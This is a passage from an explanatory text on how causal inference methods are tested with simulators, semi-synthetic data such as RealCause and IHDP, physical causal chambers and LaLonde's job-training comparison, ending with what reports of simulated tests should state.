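The second test used two SCMs that generate data with the same distribution. In both, X₂ equals its noise u when X₁ is zero or more. When X₁ is negative, X₂ is u − 1 in the first model and −u in the second. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, both rules for negative X₁ spread X₂ evenly between −1 and 0. In a case with a positive X₁ and X₂ = 0.8, u is also 0.8. If X₁ had been negative in that case, X₂ would have been −0.2 in the first model and −0.8 in the second.

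CausalNF's error was 0.158 on the first model and 0.583 on the second. With the same ambiguity in another equation as well, the errors were 0.147 and 1.037. Theory implies that no method can be right about both models. In the experiment, CausalNF's answers consistently matched the first, probably because it represents each variable as an increasing function of its noise. A developer who tested it only on the first model would have reported a small error and seen no sign of the problem.

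### Fitting the simulator to real data

Researchers often try to support the third premise by building the simulator from real records. Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020), in *RealCause*, present a generator that works in three steps:

1. It takes people's recorded characteristics from a real dataset.
2. It fits neural networks that predict the treatment from the characteristics, and the outcome from the characteristics and the treatment.
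3. It draws a new treatment and outcome for each person from these networks.

The networks can produce outcomes both with and without the treatment, so the software can calculate the true effect in the generated data. Most of the team's statistical tests found no detectable difference between generated and real records. The team used the generator to compare over 1,500 estimators. Within a given type of model, the settings that gave the best outcome predictions usually also gave the best effect estimates. Neal and colleagues argue that the generator's realism lets researchers trust such results.

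We can check a generator's causal answers by comparing its effect with a known one. IHDP, the childcare dataset, allows this because its outcomes are simulated. Neal and colleagues reported an average effect of 4.19, compared with a true effect of 4.02. Poinsot and colleagues repeated this comparison with different random seeds and with different versions of the dataset, each with newly simulated outcomes.

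| Runs | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Published run | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Same version of the data, 20 seeds | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| 100 versions of the data, one seed | 0.95 | 9.45 |

The published run was lucky. When the team averaged the error over 20 seeds for each of the 100 versions, the lowest average was 0.19. About half of the averages were below 0.5, but ten were above 2, mostly in versions with unusual true effects.

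These errors mean that RealCause can generate data that resembles the records without reproducing the causal effect behind them. Its answers are still correct for the data it generates, because it calculates them from its own networks. Poinsot and colleagues say the ranking of methods is also unstable, but they give figures only for the effect.

Selecting the most realistic generators did not help much. The team kept only the networks whose treatments and outcomes passed a realism check and compared their errors with those of the full set. The difference was statistically significant in 1 of 100 versions, fewer than the five or so expected by chance at the usual threshold. But with only 20 networks per version, the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

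Hidden confounding is one reason a generator can fit the data well and still give the wrong causal effect. A generator fitted perfectly to T and Y from the running example would reproduce the table but give an incorrect effect of 2. RealCause assumes that the recorded characteristics are the only common causes of treatment and outcome, and comparing the recorded columns cannot test this assumption.

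The other reason is a shortage of data. This probably explains the errors on IHDP, whose simulator calculates outcomes only from recorded characteristics. IHDP has 139 treated children, and RealCause trains on half of the data, so for many kinds of children the network must estimate the treated outcome from very few examples. A generator can estimate these outcomes badly and still produce records that look right overall, because the real data contain few of them.

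### Real mothers and children, simulated treatments

A less ambitious design keeps people's real characteristics but lets the designer write the equations for treatment and outcome. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* to test TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. TabPFN predicted each person's chance of treatment and expected outcome, and a standard formula combined the two predictions into an estimate of the treatment effect. With enough data, the formula gives the right answer if either prediction is accurate.

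The characteristics came from 4,802 mother–child pairs in an American study of pregnancy. The team varied the 2016 competition's rules for treatments and outcomes to create 44 simulated processes. These differ in the shape of the equations, the share of people treated, the strength of the recorded confounding, how much the treatment effect varies, and how similar treated and untreated people are. Each process produced 50 datasets of 1,000 pairs.

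TabPFN had the lowest error in all 35 processes where the average effect was identifiable. Its average bias was 0.8%, compared with 1.6% for the next best method. For the average effect among treated people, it had the lowest error in 38 of the 44 processes.

These results depend on cross-fitting, where each person's treatment and outcome are predicted by a model that has not seen that person's data. Without it, TabPFN memorised who had been treated. In the main analysis, its bias for the average effect then rose to 2.7%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 58% of the time. The first premise therefore holds for TabPFN only when it is used with cross-fitting.

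The evidence for the second premise is broad only in that the 44 processes cover many shapes of equation. Weckstein and colleagues borrowed the design from other researchers, which limits their freedom to favour TabPFN. But the processes share one set of characteristics and one family of equations, so they are not 44 independent confirmations. The recorded characteristics also include all the confounders in every process. The study is therefore good evidence that TabPFN adjusts well for recorded confounders, but it provides no evidence about hidden ones, as the team acknowledges.

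The team's other simulation shows that the usual checks can mislead users. The methods received distorted versions of the true confounders. A simple regression model made treated and untreated people look similar on these versions, which analysts normally find reassuring, but its estimate of the effect was badly biased.

### Machines with known causes

Physical devices include influences that no programmer wrote. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two such devices, the light tunnel and a wind tunnel with fans and air-pressure sensors. A computer sets the lamps, filters and fans to chosen values, so the team could work out the causal graph from physics and check it with randomised experiments. The wind tunnel has a natural hidden confounder, because the air pressure outside affects all of its pressure sensors. A missing arrow in the graph does not prove that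 there is no effect, since the effect may have been too weak to detect.

Two causal discovery algorithms found the strong, nearly linear effects of the light source on the sensors but struggled with the curved effects of the filters and the weak effects of small extra lamps. A third, PCMCI+, did about as badly as random guessing on data from the wind tunnel. Gamella and colleagues note that these data match the setting PCMCI+ is meant for. But PCMCI+ assumes no hidden common causes, and the outside air pressure may be one. A failure in a simulator is easier to interpret, because the tester can make sure every assumption holds.

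A device and a simulator are most informative when used together. In experiments on recovering causes from images, Gamella and colleagues gave the same lamp and filter settings to the real light tunnel and to their simulator. One method scored 0.89 out of 1 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones, although the two sets look much alike. The method assumes that the same causes always produce the same image, which is true in the simulator but not in the tunnel, where the lamps flicker and the camera adds noise. The team concludes that the method is very sensitive to this noise.

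The team points out that a method that fails on a system as simple as the tunnel will probably fail on more complex ones, but a method that succeeds there may still fail elsewhere. They also chose the lamp and filter settings with a simulated structural causal model (SCM), so their test covers how causes become images, not how causes affect each other in nature. Researchers still use the tunnel. For example, *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) trains classifiers under two sets of conditions and tests them under a third.

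### Job training with and without a trial

Another kind of test pairs a trial with ordinary records. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde did this with a real job-training programme. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, review his study and the debate that followed. The programme had randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to training or a control group. Among 722 men, training raised 1978 earnings by about $886.

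LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and tested whether the statistical methods of the time could still reproduce the trial's result. Average earnings in 1975 were about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial. The estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, as if training had reduced earnings. Measures of how well each model fitted the data were little help in identifying the better estimates.

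In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results, with estimates close to the trial's. They used men whose earnings were known for two years before the programme and compared them only with survey men who had similar records.

Imbens and Xu find that many modern methods give similar estimates on these data, provided that the groups compared are similar. They then use the methods to estimate the training's effect on 1975 earnings, which must be zero because the training had not yet happened. The results generally do not support the assumption that the recorded characteristics capture all the confounding. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that their estimates are correct, because methods that all omit the same confounder can give the same wrong estimate.

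RealCause, which Neal and colleagues fitted to the same job-training data, has this problem too. Its generator based on one of the two surveys passed every realism test, but these estimates cast doubt on the assumption it relies on.

The trial's estimate is not exact either. In the subset of men that Dehejia and Wahba used, the estimated effect was $1,794, about twice the original figure, perhaps because these men had been unemployed for longer. The data also come from a single American programme in the 1970s. Keith and colleagues note that paired studies are realistic and leave the tester few choices, but they prefer to resample trials because suitable comparison groups often do not exist.

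### What a report of a simulated test must state

Poinsot and colleagues list five things that every report should describe. For a test based on the running example, they could be:

- **The causal models:** T = aU + e_T and Y = T + 2U + e_Y, with standard normal noise and a between 0.01 and 3.
- **The questions:** the average effect of do(T = 1) relative to do(T = 0).
- **The data:** 1,000 rows with U hidden, no selection and no measurement error.
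- **The generation procedure:** how the program draws a, the noise and the rows.
- **The resulting distribution:** how often each kind of model appears.

Authors often leave out the last two, even though they can change the result. If the program draws *a* evenly between 0.01 and 3, the average bias of a plain regression is 0.77. If it draws *a* evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that values between 0.01 and 0.1 are as common as values between 0.1 and 1, the average bias is 0.43. The range of *a* is the same in both cases, so reporting only the range would not distinguish them.

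Readers need to know which of the method's assumptions hold in each part of the test and whether the data determine the answer. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a method failed because it is inaccurate or because the question could not be answered from the data. A report of the test should give results for each condition separately, with the spread across seeds and datasets and the number of failed runs. It should also include who designed the simulator, how the researchers tuned each method, and whether any method had trained on similar simulations.

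A claim about real use also requires evidence about the real system. Panayiotou and colleagues intend their generator for studying methods under controlled conditions, not as a benchmark for real-world deployment. For a training programme, the evidence could be a written admission rule. If the office assigns people strictly by that rule and the table records everything the rule uses, an analyst can adjust for those columns, and motivation will not bias the comparison. If people sign themselves up, a good score on simulations without hidden confounders is little reason to trust the estimate.
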